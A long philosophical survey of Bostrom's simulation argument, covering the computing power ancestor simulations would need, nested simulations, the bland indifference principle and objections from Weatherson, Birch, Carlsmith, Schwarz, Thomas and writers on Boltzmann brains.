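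Edge and Brown are right that the paper contains no calculation for the many-brains case. Vazza's coarser simulation of Earth needs around 10^82 operations for each simulated second, while Bostrom's simulation of all human history needs at most about 10^37 in total. Under Vazza's own rule about heat, Bostrom's version would need at least about 4 × 10^16 joules if each operation erases one bit at room temperature. A one-gigawatt power station produces that much energy in 16 months.

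Bostrom, however, hasn't calculated how much computation a consistent shared world would take either. Simulators would have to remember what people had observed and make each new result agree with it, including results that nobody inside could have predicted. That work should grow with the number of observations, not the volume of the planet, so there is good reason to expect it to take far less computation than Vazza's Earth. Some observations could still take a lot of computation. Bostrom discusses a 2017 result by Ringel and Kovrizhin that ordinary computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, and he answers that simulators could use quantum computers or fake the appearances. If making the world consistent took a million times as much computation as simulating the brains, a single planet-sized computer would need nearly 500,000 years to run a trillion ancestor simulations,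 but it could still run two million in a year.

Vazza also asks whether a universe with different physics could run his coarser simulation of Earth. He generated a million imaginary universes, letting six physical constants vary over 20 orders of magnitude, and found combinations that would work. His claim that the simulation is impossible therefore applies only to simulators whose physics matches ours. This exception does little to help Bostrom's argument, because he draws his evidence about computing power from our own physics. His argument requires that simulating brains and a partial world take little enough computing power to be feasible under the laws we know.

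### Does undecidability rule out a simulated universe?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) claim that no computer, however large, could simulate our universe. They start from Gödel's incompleteness theorem: for any consistent set of axioms that can express arithmetic and that a computer could list, some true statements in its language can't be proved from the axioms. Faizal and colleagues suppose that a final theory of physics would be such a set, and that its unprovable truths would include physical facts, such as the exact internal state of a particular black hole. They conclude that nature must contain something beyond computation, which they represent by adding an uncomputable list of truths to the theory. A simulation follows an algorithm, so it would leave these truths out.

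Redden replies in *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) that they confuse proving facts about a system with running it. He uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a few fixed rules. No algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down. A laptop can still run the game, because computing the next step doesn't require knowing this. A universe would be impossible to simulate only if its next state depended on solving an uncomputable problem, and nobody has found a physical process that works this way.

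Redden's comment is a short personal project that hasn't been peer reviewed, but the distinction is sound and it defeats the main argument. Faizal and colleagues cite genuine results, for example that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system of many particles will reach thermal equilibrium. But a simulator only has to move one system forward in time, which doesn't require answering the general question.

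Even if physics were uncomputable, Bostrom's simulators could fake its appearance as long as they could compute the people. So only the paper's use of the Lucas-Penrose argument bears on ancestor simulations. That argument holds that human mathematicians can grasp truths that no algorithm can reach. If this were true and brains used uncomputable physics, an ordinary computer could not reproduce human thought. This would be another way for substrate-independence to fail, but it rests on a disputed claim about minds that Gödel's theorem does not establish. Simulators might also build machines that use the same uncomputable physics, a possibility that Faizal and colleagues exclude by assuming that every simulation is algorithmic.

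### Computers that simulate themselves

The physicist David Wolpert reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024). He proves that a universe could contain a computer that simulates that entire universe, including the computer itself. The proof assumes that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out everything the universe does, and that the universe can carry out anything a Turing machine does, given the right starting conditions.

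A computer simulating its own universe would not need an endless series of descriptions of itself, because Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain its own complete code and compute with it, much as some short programs print their own text. The simulated universe would contain the same computer running the same program, which would simulate another such universe, and each level would contain a person exactly like you. Wolpert thinks it is meaningless to ask which of them is really you. Mapping Ignorance's *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (2026) reports that his framework also allows closed loops of universes that simulate one another, in which no universe would be base reality.

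An earlier paper, *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022), argues that a simulation run from inside a universe cannot include its own computer if the simulated time is ahead of the computer's time. Both results can be true, because Wolpert's computer takes longer to simulate a stretch of its own future than that stretch lasts.

Wolpert says he proves only logical possibility and does not ask whether our physics permits such a machine. His computer can add memory whenever it needs more, which a planet-sized computer cannot do. His theorem removes one objection in principle to simulations within simulations, but it does not address how much computing power they would need.

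### Simulations within simulations

If a simulated civilisation matures and builds its own planet-sized computer, the simulators can't easily fake the computer's output, because the civilisation can check the results. Reproducing one second of the computer's work takes 10^42 operations, at least 60,000 times as many as simulating all of the human history before it.

Suppose every civilisation runs a million ancestor simulations, and each simulated civilisation matures and does the same. A planet-sized computer in base reality would finish the first level in 15 seconds, counting only the computation needed to simulate the brains and using the highest estimate for it. The second level, with a trillion simulations, would take about six months. The third would take nearly 500,000 years, and the fourth about 475 billion years, over 30 times the present age of the universe.

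Bostrom suggests that simulators could stop simulated civilisations from using too much computing power, or end a simulation soon after its computing needs became excessive, perhaps while keeping its inhabitants in existence elsewhere. He infers that unless base reality allows infinite computation, most civilisations would be "leaf nodes", simulated civilisations that never run genuine simulations of their own.

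Simple counting supports him. With finite computing power, the levels of simulation must end somewhere. If each civilisation that runs simulations runs a million, then only about one civilisation in a million runs any. The rest run none, whether because their simulators stop them, they die out first or they aren't interested. Where simulated civilisations would otherwise mature and run simulations, their simulators have to stop them, so a simulated civilisation close to maturity has some reason to fear a shutdown.

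This complicates Bostrom's claim that if we ran ancestor simulations ourselves, we would have to conclude we are simulated, because the conclusion depends on how many levels of simulation the simulators are willing to support. If they always stopped simulated civilisations before those civilisations could run ancestor simulations, any civilisation that ran them would be in base reality, and our success would show that we are not simulated. If they let one level of a million simulated civilisations run such simulations, nearly all the civilisations running them would be simulated, and Bostrom's conclusion would hold.

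## If most minds like mine are simulated, should I think I am?

The trilemma's third proposition, that f_sim is close to one, is a claim about a population. You could accept it and still ask which part of the population you belong to. Bostrom connects the two with what he calls a bland indifference principle:

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

If you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, your credence that you are simulated should also be x. This principle applies only if you have no information that makes your own experiences more or less likely than other people's to be simulated.

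Nobody knows f_sim, so you have to average over its possible values. If you think there is a one-third chance that f_sim is nearly one and a two-thirds chance that it is nearly zero, your credence that you are simulated should be about one third. SSA and SIA are both consistent with the principle, but they can disagree about how likely each value of f_sim is. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a single original history stands alone or has nine simulated copies. Under SSA, the probability of the copies stays at 1/2, so your credence that you are simulated is 45%. SIA raises that probability to 10/11, because the outcome with copies contains ten times as many people, and your credence rises to about 82%.

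### Bostrom's case for indifference

Bostrom separates two cases. In the easier one, all the minds have the same experiences and information as yours. In the harder one, the minds are like yours only in being typical human minds, and each has its own experiences. The simulation argument needs the harder case, because people in an ancestor simulation lead different lives.

He supports it with an analogy. Suppose that x% of people carry a certain sequence in their junk DNA. The sequence has no effects noticeable without a gene test and doesn't correlate with anything observable. If you haven't had the test, your credence that you carry it should be x%. Carriers have different minds from non-carriers, but only because everyone's mind is different, and this is no reason to choose another number.

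He next argues that if 999 people in every 1,000 are simulated, 999 win when everyone bets that they are simulated, and only one wins when everyone bets that they are not. Betting on being simulated therefore produces more winners, but a critic can reply that the one original person has better evidence than the rest and should not follow a policy designed for all of them.

Finally, Bostrom imagines a series of worlds in which 98%, 99%, 99.9% and 99.9999% of people are simulated. If everyone is simulated, you can deduce that you are, so your credence that you are simulated should plausibly approach certainty as the simulated fraction, x, approaches one. But many rules other than Bostrom's have the same limit. Suppose that evidence like yours is k times as common among original people as among simulated ones. Your credence should then be x / (x + k(1 − x)), which also approaches one as x does.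 If k is 1,000, your credence should be only 9% when x is 99%, but 99.9% when x is 99.9999%. The limiting case therefore doesn't establish that your credence must equal x, though it does suggest that modest evidence of being original will make little difference if simulated people are numerous enough.

Philosophers have good reason to distrust indifference principles in general. Suppose you know only that a square's sides are between zero and two metres long. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible lengths, the chance that the sides are shorter than one metre is 1/2. If you spread it evenly over the possible areas, the chance is 1/4. This is a version of Bertrand's paradox. Bostrom's principle avoids it by dividing credence only among observers, who can be counted individually, and never among rival theories of the world.

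You can also accept the principle without accepting the doomsday argument, which treats you as a random pick from all of history even though you know which century you live in. Bostrom's principle applies only when you don't know which group you are in. According to Bostrom's summary, Lewis (2013), *The doomsday argument and the simulation argument*, concludes that the doomsday argument fails and the simulation argument succeeds.

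### Weatherson's four readings

In *Are You a Sim?*, Brian Weatherson grants for the sake of argument that most people like us are simulated, and disputes only the inference that you should therefore think you probably are. He points out that Bostrom defends the principle behind this inference by applying it to other properties, such as carrying a gene. Bostrom therefore seems to rely on a general rule that if a fraction x of people have some property, your credence that you have it should be x. Weatherson tests four readings of this rule on Rat, an imaginary, perfectly rational person.

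If the rule applies to every property and to Rat's present credences, it is plainly false. Even if few people like spaghetti westerns, Rat knows that she does, and she shouldn't change her mind because of the statistics.

One could limit the rule to properties that Rat doesn't know whether she has. Weatherson responds by inventing a property that meets this condition. Last night Rat stubbed her toe while rocking in a chair, drinking beer, watching baseball, listening to bootleg recordings and thinking about the simulation argument. She is confident that nobody else has had quite this experience. A "suman" is either an original person who has had it or a simulated person who hasn't. Since almost nobody has had it, almost all simulated people are sumans and almost all original people are not. If more than 90% of people are simulated, more than 85% are sumans. Rat doesn't know whether she is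 simulated or whether she is a suman, so the rule gives her a credence above 90% that she is simulated and above 85% that she is a suman. Her credence that she is both must then be above 75%. Anyone who is both has not had the experience, so her credence that she has had it must be below 25%, even though she remembers having it.

The obvious repair is to exclude properties like being a suman, because Rat knows something relevant to them. Weatherson's third reading excludes any property that Rat knows she has only if she also has a more specific one. She knows that if she is a suman, she is an original suman, so the rule no longer applies to sumans. But she also knows that if she is simulated, she is a simulated person who stubbed her toe in that peculiar way. So the repair excludes being simulated too, and Bostrom's principle no longer follows. Weatherson thinks any purely formal repair will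 fail like this, since one can define "simulated" in terms of "suman" as easily as the reverse. Nelson Goodman found the same difficulty with "grue", an invented colour word that applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise.

Weatherson's last reading, which he finds reasonable, applies the rule to the credences Rat would have before she had any evidence. But Bostrom's conclusion also requires that all of Rat's evidence be independent of whether she is simulated, and Weatherson sees no good reason to believe that. Pieces of evidence can each be irrelevant alone but relevant together. For example, you can't learn whether two coin tosses match from either one alone, but you can from both. He also suspects that the argument wrongly concludes that Rat's evidence favours neither side just because we have no reason to think it favours one. The same inference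 would show that her evidence is irrelevant to whether she is a suman, which is false.

Weatherson concludes that Rat is permitted to be confident that she is original, because nobody has given her a good reason not to be. He does not conclude that she ought to be confident.

### Which readings survive

Bostrom replied in 2005 that Weatherson had misinterpreted the principle, had given no sound argument against the correct interpretation, and had not addressed the original paper's arguments for it. He also discussed the grue-like predicates and the view that evidence includes facts outside the mind.

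Bostrom's condition about information handles the unrestricted reading, and it also gives the right answer about sumans, because Rat knows about her toe and this bears directly on whether she is a suman. Weatherson would ask why it doesn't bear equally on whether she is simulated. But Rat also knows that if she carries the DNA sequence, she is a carrier who stubbed her toe, so the third reading would stop her from using the statistics about the gene too. That is an ordinary inference, and a restriction that forbids it is too strict.

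Bostrom's bet shows how the two properties differ. Everyone has had some peculiar experience and could use it to define their own version of "suman". A person is a suman in their own sense only if they are not simulated. If 999 in every 1,000 people are simulated and everyone concludes from the statistics that they are a suman in their own sense, 999 in every 1,000 will be wrong. If everyone instead concludes that they are simulated, 999 in every 1,000 will be right.

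Weatherson's reading about prior credences is the one worth defending, and his complaint about independence has a partial answer. Stubbed toes and evenings of baseball are about as common in an accurate ancestor simulation as outside it, which is a positive reason to expect such evidence to favour neither side. The match need not be perfect. By the formula above, evidence ten times as common among original people hardly matters if simulated people outnumber them by a million to one.

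Being famous might be evidence of being simulated. In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom discusses simulators who model a few prominent people in full and fill in the rest as unconscious extras. Famous people would then make up an unusually large share of simulated observers, so someone like Elon Musk would have more reason than most to suspect that he is simulated. Bostrom calls the epistemology here "murky". He restricts the original argument to ancestor simulations partly because it is less clear that the indifference principle applies to very different minds.

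### Can you see that you are not simulated?

The defence so far assumes that Rat's evidence consists of her experiences. Many philosophers deny this. On an externalist view associated with Timothy Williamson, someone who sees a dagger has different evidence from someone who hallucinates one, even if the hallucinator can't tell. Weatherson adds a version based on W. V. Quine's view that our evidence is the stimulation of our sense organs. If Rat's evidence includes the fact that something is stimulating her eyes, she cannot be simulated, because a simulated person has only simulated eyes. On either view k is infinite, so the number of simulated people doesn't affect whether Rat should think she is one.

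Weatherson develops the point in a blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (2004). A simulated person can't tell that they are not material, but it doesn't follow that a material person can't tell that they are material. After four martinis, you may be unable to distinguish your abilities from those you had after two. But after two, you may still know that you can manage the stairs. A rock is the extreme case, since it can't distinguish its state from yours, but you can. Weatherson therefore thinks he can simply see that he is material. He admits that if he is simulated, "all bets are off".

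The externalist view is coherent, and Bostrom cannot refute it by pointing out that simulated people would say the same. But evidence that your perception is unreliable normally gives you reason to doubt it, even if it is in fact working well. Suppose you see a wall that looks red, and a trustworthy guide tells you that 999 of the 1,000 rooms in the building have white walls under red lamps. You may be in the one room with a red wall and seeing it correctly, but it would still be reckless to stay certain that it is red. An externalist must either defend staying certain about the wall or explain why learning that f_sim is 99.9% is different. The gene analogy doesn't settle this, because carrying the gene doesn't affect how well you perceive the world, whereas being simulated might.

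The same post has an objection that doesn't rely on externalism. Weatherson knows he isn't feeling cold, so he sees no reason to count people who feel cold among those he might be. The relevant people are those whose experiences he couldn't distinguish from his own, and he is probably the only one. If he is material, 100% of that group is material, and statistics about everyone else seem irrelevant.

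Narrowing the group this far makes statistics useless in ordinary cases too. In a group containing only you, the fraction carrying the DNA sequence is either 0% or 100%, and you look at the wider population because you don't know which. Weatherson concludes that 100% of his group is material because he starts from the belief that he is material. He argues that he is entitled to his ordinary beliefs until someone shows them to be false, so the objection depends on whether knowing f_sim is enough reason to doubt them.

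### Could we be an early generation?

Perhaps nobody is simulated yet, and we are the original people who will one day build the simulations. Joe Rogan pressed this possibility on Bostrom in a 2019 podcast, and Bostrom calls it Rogan's "notorious" fourth option in the FAQ.

Bostrom agrees that we could be an early generation but asks how probable that is. Suppose one original history eventually leads to a million ancestor simulations. All 1,000,001 histories contain people who check the date and find that it is 2026. The simulated people live much later in base reality, but they can't see the date there. If all these people guess that they are in an early generation, only those in the original history are right.

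The objection would succeed if we could tell what the date is in base reality. It would also be stronger if the population included only people who exist now, which would exclude future simulated people. Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, notes that presentists, who hold that only present things exist, might object to indifference on this ground. But in Leslie's emerald case, the century with more recipients is the better bet even for a presentist, which suggests that future people do count.

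Someone might instead mean that the simulations may never happen. That is a reason to think f_sim is low, which leads to one of the first two propositions, but it is not a reason to reject the principle itself.

### Brains formed by chance

Some cosmological theories predict that the universe will last so long after the stars die that random movements of particles will occasionally form a working brain. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains, and philosophers also call them freak observers. They would form extremely rarely, but given enough time they would far outnumber ordinary people, and more of them than ordinary people would have experiences exactly like yours.

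Crawford uses freak observers to argue against Bostrom in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013). If the number of simulated people gives me reason to think I am simulated, the number of freak observers gives me reason to think I am a freak observer. I can't be both, so arguments of the same form support conflicting conclusions. Crawford thinks the mistake is to treat evidence that simulated people or freak observers exist as a reason to think I am one of them.

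Bostrom answers that the error may be in the cosmology rather than the reasoning. If a theory implies that nearly all observers with our experiences are Boltzmann brains, and we are confident that we are not, we have grounds to reject the theory. He says cosmologists now mostly use the problem this way.

A critic could use the same reply to reject the third proposition, starting from confidence that we are not simulated, provided they accept one of the other two propositions. But that confidence has less support than confidence that we are not Boltzmann brains. A typical Boltzmann brain has jumbled experiences and vanishes almost at once, and its apparent memories of physics lectures are accidents. Pittard uses this to argue that you could not rationally conclude that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. Your only reason to think so would be what scientists appear to have told you, and if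 you were a Boltzmann brain you would know nothing about what they had said. An accurate ancestor simulation, however, would contain orderly experiences and real lectures by simulated physicists, though Birch challenges Bostrom on whether those lectures would be evidence about f_sim.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, reject indifference and keep the cosmology. They write BB for the hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain, OO for the hypothesis that you are an ordinary observer, and E for all your evidence. Bayes' theorem then gives:

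Pr(BB | E) / Pr(OO | E) = [Pr(BB) / Pr(OO)] × [Pr(E | BB) / Pr(E | OO)]

They assume that before learning any cosmology you were right to think it very unlikely that you were a Boltzmann brain. If the odds were 1 to 100, they would become even only if your evidence were 100 times as probable for a Boltzmann brain as for an ordinary observer. But your evidence is less probable for a Boltzmann brain, because a Boltzmann brain could have any experience, including endless incoherent ones, while an ordinary observer's experiences have to fit a stable world. Orderly experience therefore lowers the odds that you are a Boltzmann brain, even if it also shows that the universe contains vast numbers of them.

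This method would leave your credence roughly where it started if you applied it to simulated people. An accurate ancestor simulation makes your experiences about as probable as ordinary life does, so the last ratio is close to one. Someone who began nearly certain that they were original could then learn that f_sim is 99.9% and stay nearly certain. This challenges Bostrom more seriously than the conflict with freak observers does, because it works even if evidence consists only of experiences.

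Pittard defends a principle he calls Center Indifference, which Dogramaci and Schoenfield reject. On this principle, if two observers exist in the same world and your evidence fits both, you should give equal credence to being either. If you knew that the world contained 1,000 exact duplicates of you, 999 of them Boltzmann brains, your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should be 999 in 1,000. We usually prefer theories that are simpler or explain more, but simplicity can't favour either possibility here because the two differ only over which observer is you.

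Dogramaci and Schoenfield also argue that Center Indifference puts absurd limits on how far evidence can support a scientific theory, because even a perfectly reliable ordinary observer could not be confident that Boltzmann brains are in the majority. Pittard replies that this argument rests on a confusion and that the principle has no such consequence.

Pittard's reason for equal credence seems persuasive when the duplicates are not deranged. Suppose a clinic scans you while you sleep and wakes 999 exact copies in rooms identical to yours. It would be odd to wake up nearly certain that you were the original because you had been certain of being an ordinary person the night before. Those who reject indifference about simulations must either accept that result or explain why being simulated deserves a lower prior credence than being a copy. They could say that simulated people are deceived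 about the world in a way the copies are not, but that depends on whether people in an accurate simulation have mostly false beliefs. The principle also covers people who are merely similar, and for them it still needs the argument from the gene.

### When the populations are infinite

f_sim isn't a definite number when the original and simulated populations are both infinite, although everything so far has assumed it is. Suppose there are infinitely many planets, each with one original person and 999 simulated ones. It seems that 99.9% of people are simulated. But because there are infinitely many of both, we can also sort the same people, leaving nobody out, into groups of 999 original people and one simulated person. Now it seems that 0.1% are simulated. We can't determine which grouping is correct by counting alone.

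Bostrom's limiting density is the value that the fraction inside a sphere approaches as the sphere keeps growing. It rules out the rearrangement because it depends on location. In the example, it is 99.9%. The new groups draw their members from planets further and further apart, so they don't affect the count within a sphere. Bostrom counts observations instead of people, and his sphere is in spacetime, so it grows into the past and future as well as outwards.

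The limit does not always exist. If simulated people were common in one shell of space, rare in a much larger shell around it, common again in a still larger one, and so on, the fraction could keep rising and falling as the region grows. In an expanding universe, most of a region's volume can lie close to its edge, and then the limit may depend on the region's shape. These problems also arise in cosmology and are not specific to Bostrom's argument, but they mean that f_sim has a value only relative to a choice of measure.

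Extending the sphere through time also brings Boltzmann brains back into the count. If people and computers exist only while there are stars or other sources of energy, but brains keep forming by chance forever afterwards, a growing sphere takes in more and more of the later era. Chance-formed brains with human-type experiences would eventually outnumber simulated and original people together, and f_sim would fall towards zero however many ancestor simulations were run. Bostrom's argument therefore works in an infinite universe only if the cosmologies Crawford relies on are false or there is a reason to exclude Boltzmann brains from the count.

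## Does the argument undermine its own evidence?

If you know f_sim, you can use the indifference principle to work out how likely you are to be simulated. But we estimate f_sim from what we learn about the world around us, such as how fast neurons fire and how much computing a planet-sized machine could do. If we are simulated, what we have learned describes a simulated world, and the world containing the computer that runs us may be very different. So anyone who concludes that we are simulated seems to lose their reason for concluding it.

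### Trusting some evidence and not the rest

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, presents the problem as a conflict between three claims:

- Good Evidence: science supports claims about the physical limits of computation.
- Impoverished Evidence: my evidence supports no empirical claim that bears on whether I am simulated, such as the claim that I have two physically real hands.
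- Parity of Evidence: my access to the facts about what I am made of is at least as good as my access to the facts about the limits of computation.

Bostrom needs Good Evidence to argue that civilisations could run enormous numbers of simulations. He needs Impoverished Evidence because his indifference principle doesn't apply to anyone who has evidence about whether they are simulated. Together, these claims contradict Parity of Evidence, so he has to deny it and hold that we know more about what a planet-sized computer could do than about what our own hands are made of. Birch calls this selective scepticism and sees no good reason for it.

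One defence is that a computer's limits are the same whatever it is made of, so studying simulated computers tells us about real ones. Birch answers that the limits depend on the material, since Bostrom himself suggests that computers made of plasma or nuclear matter might be faster. They also depend on physical laws, which may differ where the simulators live.

A more modest defence is that our computers set a minimum for the simulators' computing power, because any work a simulated computer does is also work for the machine simulating it. But this covers only work that some computer has really done, and nobody has built a planet-sized computer. Simulators could give us physics books that imply such a computer is possible without being able to run one themselves. If I am simulated, my experience shows that they can run at least one mind, but for all I know they need a computer the size of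 a galaxy to do it.

### Bostrom's two cases

Bostrom replies in his FAQ that the trilemma holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, the underlying reality must permit simulations and contain at least one, and he counts the third proposition as true. If we are not, our evidence about computing describes base reality, and the usual reasoning shows that at least one of the three propositions is probably true.

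This reasoning works if the third proposition is that we are simulated, which is close to the FAQ's wording. It doesn't work for the 2003 version, which is that f_sim is close to one. Simulators who needed a galaxy-sized computer for each mind might run only a few. We could then be simulated even though most people like us were not. The two cases therefore support a weaker claim, that either we are simulated or one of the three propositions from 2003 is true.

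Birch argues that we can no longer use the weaker claim to judge how seriously to take the simulation hypothesis. Under the original trilemma, someone whose credences in the first two propositions total 70% must give at least 30% to the third, and by the indifference principle must be roughly 30% or more confident that they are simulated. With four possibilities, they need only give 30% to the conditional claim that f_sim is close to one if they are not simulated. To reach the old conclusion, Bostrom needs another rule: given that f_sim is x if I am not simulated, my credence that I am simulated should be at least x.

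To test this rule, Birch changes the gene example. Someone tells you that 60% of people carry a certain DNA sequence, but you know that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you have no reason to think you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to trust the figure. If you do have a reason, it is evidence about whether you carry the sequence, so you shouldn't rely on indifference. Either way, it isn't clear that your credence that you carry the sequence should be at least 60%.

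A commenter called Benja challenged this in an online discussion, *Paper: On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, by deriving the disputed rule from Bostrom's ordinary principle. The claim "f_sim is x if I am not simulated" is true in just two cases. Either f_sim is x, or it has some other value and I am simulated. In the first case, Bostrom's principle gives a credence of x that I am simulated, and in the second, the credence is 1. If the first case has probability p, the average credence is px + (1 − p), which is at least x.

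Birch conceded that he had stated the rule wrongly, but said that Benja's two cases omit the fact that, in the first case, my evidence about f_sim is also true. Evidence about base reality is much more likely to be true for someone who lives there, so assuming that it is true makes it less likely that I am simulated. My credence in that case could therefore be lower than x. Benja replied that the credences in Bostrom's principle already take account of everything we know, so Birch is rejecting the principle. To do that, he would have to identify something that we observe and almost no simulated people do.

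Benja correctly identifies where the disagreement lies, and Birch is right about the direction of the effect, but its size depends on how many simulated people have accurate evidence. If f_sim is 99.9% and accurate evidence is 100 times as common among original people as among simulated ones, the credence that we are simulated falls only to 91%. Simulators who copied their own history would presumably copy their own physics too, so accurate evidence should be common in ancestor simulations. But if the simulators invented our physics, we have no way to estimate how common it is.

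### Finding yourself in a story, or choosing between stories

In his thesis, Carlsmith separates simulation arguments that rely on empirical assumptions, for example about the computing power of advanced civilisations, from those that do not. He has called the first kind Type 1 and the second Type 2.

In a Type 1 argument, we take our ordinary picture of the world, add that our descendants will run many simulations, and ask which of the people in that picture we are. Suppose you wake in a white room and a sign says there are nine simulated people and one original person in rooms like this. If you believe the sign, you should be about 90% confident that you are simulated, as with the red and blue doors. Now suppose the sign says the nine simulated people are all squid-people with tentacles. You can see that you have human arms, so if the sign is true, you are the original.

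Carlsmith thinks our situation is more like the second room. We start our picture of the world from what we see, such as a man called Joe with certain books on his shelf, and then add the simulations that later generations will run. By then nobody will know which books Joe owned, so no simulated person in the picture sees exactly these books. Joe sees them, so he can work out that he is the original.

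He agrees that this seems a bad reason for Joe to feel safe. If a machine copied people perfectly, except that each copy saw its own pattern of random light specks, it would be silly to decide that you were the original because you had noticed a particular speck. But ignoring the bookshelf while keeping the claim about how many simulations there are is a form of Birch's selective scepticism. A Type 1 argument gives no principled reason for doing so, since both belong to the same picture. If the books count as information about which group Joe belongs to, they rule out indifference, and it is unclear why they shouldn't count.

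A Type 2 argument starts from what Joe should have believed before he observed anything. Suppose the world contains one original twenty-first century and one realistic simulation of it. Nothing about Joe's books makes them more likely to turn up in the original century. Joe should therefore start with equal credence in the story where he is original and the story where he is simulated, and seeing the books can't favour either, because someone sees them in both. If there are nine simulated centuries, there are nine equally likely stories in which Joe is simulated for every one in which he is original. If he gives the original story 5%, he must give the simulated stories at least 45% in total, and he can never give the original story more than 10%.

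The bookshelf no longer matters, and Joe doesn't have to assume that what he has learned about computers is true of base reality. The same reasoning covers simulations of creatures unlike us. If our descendants planned to simulate only squid-people, we would still have to consider a story in which some other species simulates humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid-people. If that story is initially about as likely as the one in which we are original, expecting all the simulations to be of squid-people is a poor reason to think we are original.

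Carlsmith prefers Type 2 arguments but has two worries about them. The first is that they require equal credence only for stories with a similar structure, and how similar two stories are depends on how you describe them. The description "some observers believe some things" fits both the ordinary world and a world in which only your mind exists, but nobody thinks those must be equally likely. The second is that Type 2 arguments divide credence among whole worlds, which Bostrom's principle never does, so they are more exposed to puzzles like the one about the square.

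His other worry is that large numbers can overwhelm any evidence. Suppose you think a story in which you are original is ten times as likely as any one story in which you are simulated, but there are 1,000 simulated stories. The odds that you are simulated are then 1,000 to 10, or 100 to 1. Now imagine that all the evidence is against simulations. They seem to need far too much computing power, every government has banned them, and an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth. An advanced civilisation somewhere might still be running an enormous number of simulations that look exactly like this. Unless that possibility is less likely than the ordinary story by a similarly enormous factor, you should conclude that you are simulated, and the evidence about computing power becomes irrelevant.

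One can block this by refusing to compare worlds with different numbers of observers, since such worlds differ in structure. That limit suits the simple cases, where every scenario has the same number of people, but it also stops the argument from applying to many others. Someone who accepts SIA will find the limit hard to justify, since SIA makes those comparisons.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the equal starting credences. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, he argues that we should begin by giving very little credence to any scenario in which our ordinary ways of learning about the world fail. We don't take seriously the possibility that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow, although it fits all our evidence, and he treats the possibility of a hidden outer layer of reality the same way. He adds that most programs capable of producing experiences would produce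 poorer and more chaotic ones than ours, and that we can't assume in advance that someone who wants coherent experiences is running them.

A low starting credence protects Schwarz only if he applies it to simulated scenarios as a whole. If he applied it to each simulated person separately, a large enough number of them would outweigh it, as in the example with 1,000 stories. Applying it to the scenarios as a whole means giving less credence to being one of a world's simulated inhabitants, however many there are, than to being one of its few original ones. This position is stable, but it amounts to rejecting the indifference principle.

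Schwarz also grants that it may be coherent to believe the simulation hypothesis on empirical grounds. Chalmers holds that in some simulations ordinary beliefs about trees and tables are true, because "tree" refers to whatever plays the role of trees there. If so, our methods could be reliable about what exists and go wrong only when we use them to rule things out, such as further layers of reality. Our evidence about neurons and computers concerns what exists, so being simulated needn't undermine it. But this doesn't show that computers in base reality resemble ours.

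### An argument from expected ratios

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, tries to keep the empirical evidence without assuming that, if we were simulated, it would also be true of base reality. In *Simulation Expectation* (2024), he observes that it is hard even to imagine straightforward evidence that most people are simulated. If you discovered that the people in your world had created simulated people who far outnumbered them, this would directly show a high overall ratio of simulated to unsimulated people only if your world was base reality. He therefore replaces the claim that the ratio is high with a different premise.

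This premise, which he calls High Expectation, is that if I am an original person, the expected ratio of simulated to original people in a suitable reference class is high. He provisionally takes the class to be people living on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. If I am original, my evidence about computing is evidence about base reality, so the objection about misleading evidence doesn't arise. The premise can also be true even if simulations are unlikely. An expected ratio is an average weighted by probability, so a 1% chance of a million simulated people for each original gives an expected ratio of 10,000, even though the real ratio is almost certainly zero.

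His second premise, Calibration, is a form of indifference. If I know only that I belong to the class and that it contains r simulated people for each original, the odds that I am simulated should be r to 1. From this he proves the following, where R means belonging to the class:

Odds(simulated : original | R) ≥ Expected ratio(simulated : original | R and I am original)

The last premise, Admissibility, is that the rest of my evidence, such as my name and address, does not affect either side of this inequality. The result then holds given all my evidence, and since the expected ratio is high, the odds that I am simulated are also high.

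In Thomas's example, if I am original, there is a 90% chance that the class contains no simulated people and a 10% chance that it contains 100 for every original. The expected ratio is therefore 10 simulated people per original. If being original in a world with simulations has a weight of 1, then being original in a world without them has a weight of 9, because it is nine times as likely, and being simulated has a weight of 100, because it is 100 times as likely. The odds that I am simulated are 100 to 10 (1 + 9), or about 91%.

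A 10% chance of simulations has turned into a 91% chance of being in one. The increase comes from treating the 10% as a probability on the assumption that I am original. Carlsmith objects to holding on to that figure. Once you accept that very few people in a world full of simulations are original, you can respond by giving less credence to being original in such a world, and you needn't give more to being simulated. In the same example, someone could treat 10% as the overall probability that the world contains simulations:

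| What the 10% describes | Chance of simulations if I am original | Chance of simulations overall | Chance that I am simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world, assuming I am original | 10% | 92% | 91% |
| The world, with no such assumption | 0.1% | 10% | 9.9% |

Both rows satisfy Thomas's inequality, and both have an awkward consequence. Someone who accepts the first row thinks simulations almost certainly exist, although the evidence taken at face value made them unlikely. Someone who accepts the second has to say that if they learned for certain they were original, they should become almost sure that nobody runs simulations, whatever they know about future computers. If both possible worlds contain the same number of original people and each person starts with 10% credence in the world with simulations, SIA gives the first row and SSA gives the second. Whether High Expectation is true therefore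 depends partly on this dispute about how to reason from one's own existence, although Thomas describes it as basically an empirical claim.

His argument also depends on what counts as evidence. Suppose I am original and my evidence is whatever I know. I know that the universe is over ten billion years old and that vast parts of it were lifeless for billions of years. Most simulated worlds would probably only appear to be like this, because simulating a small inhabited region takes less computing power. If the reference class includes only people whose world really is vast and mostly lifeless, it contains few simulated people, and High Expectation may fail. If the class leaves this fact out, I have further evidence that I am original, and Admissibility fails.

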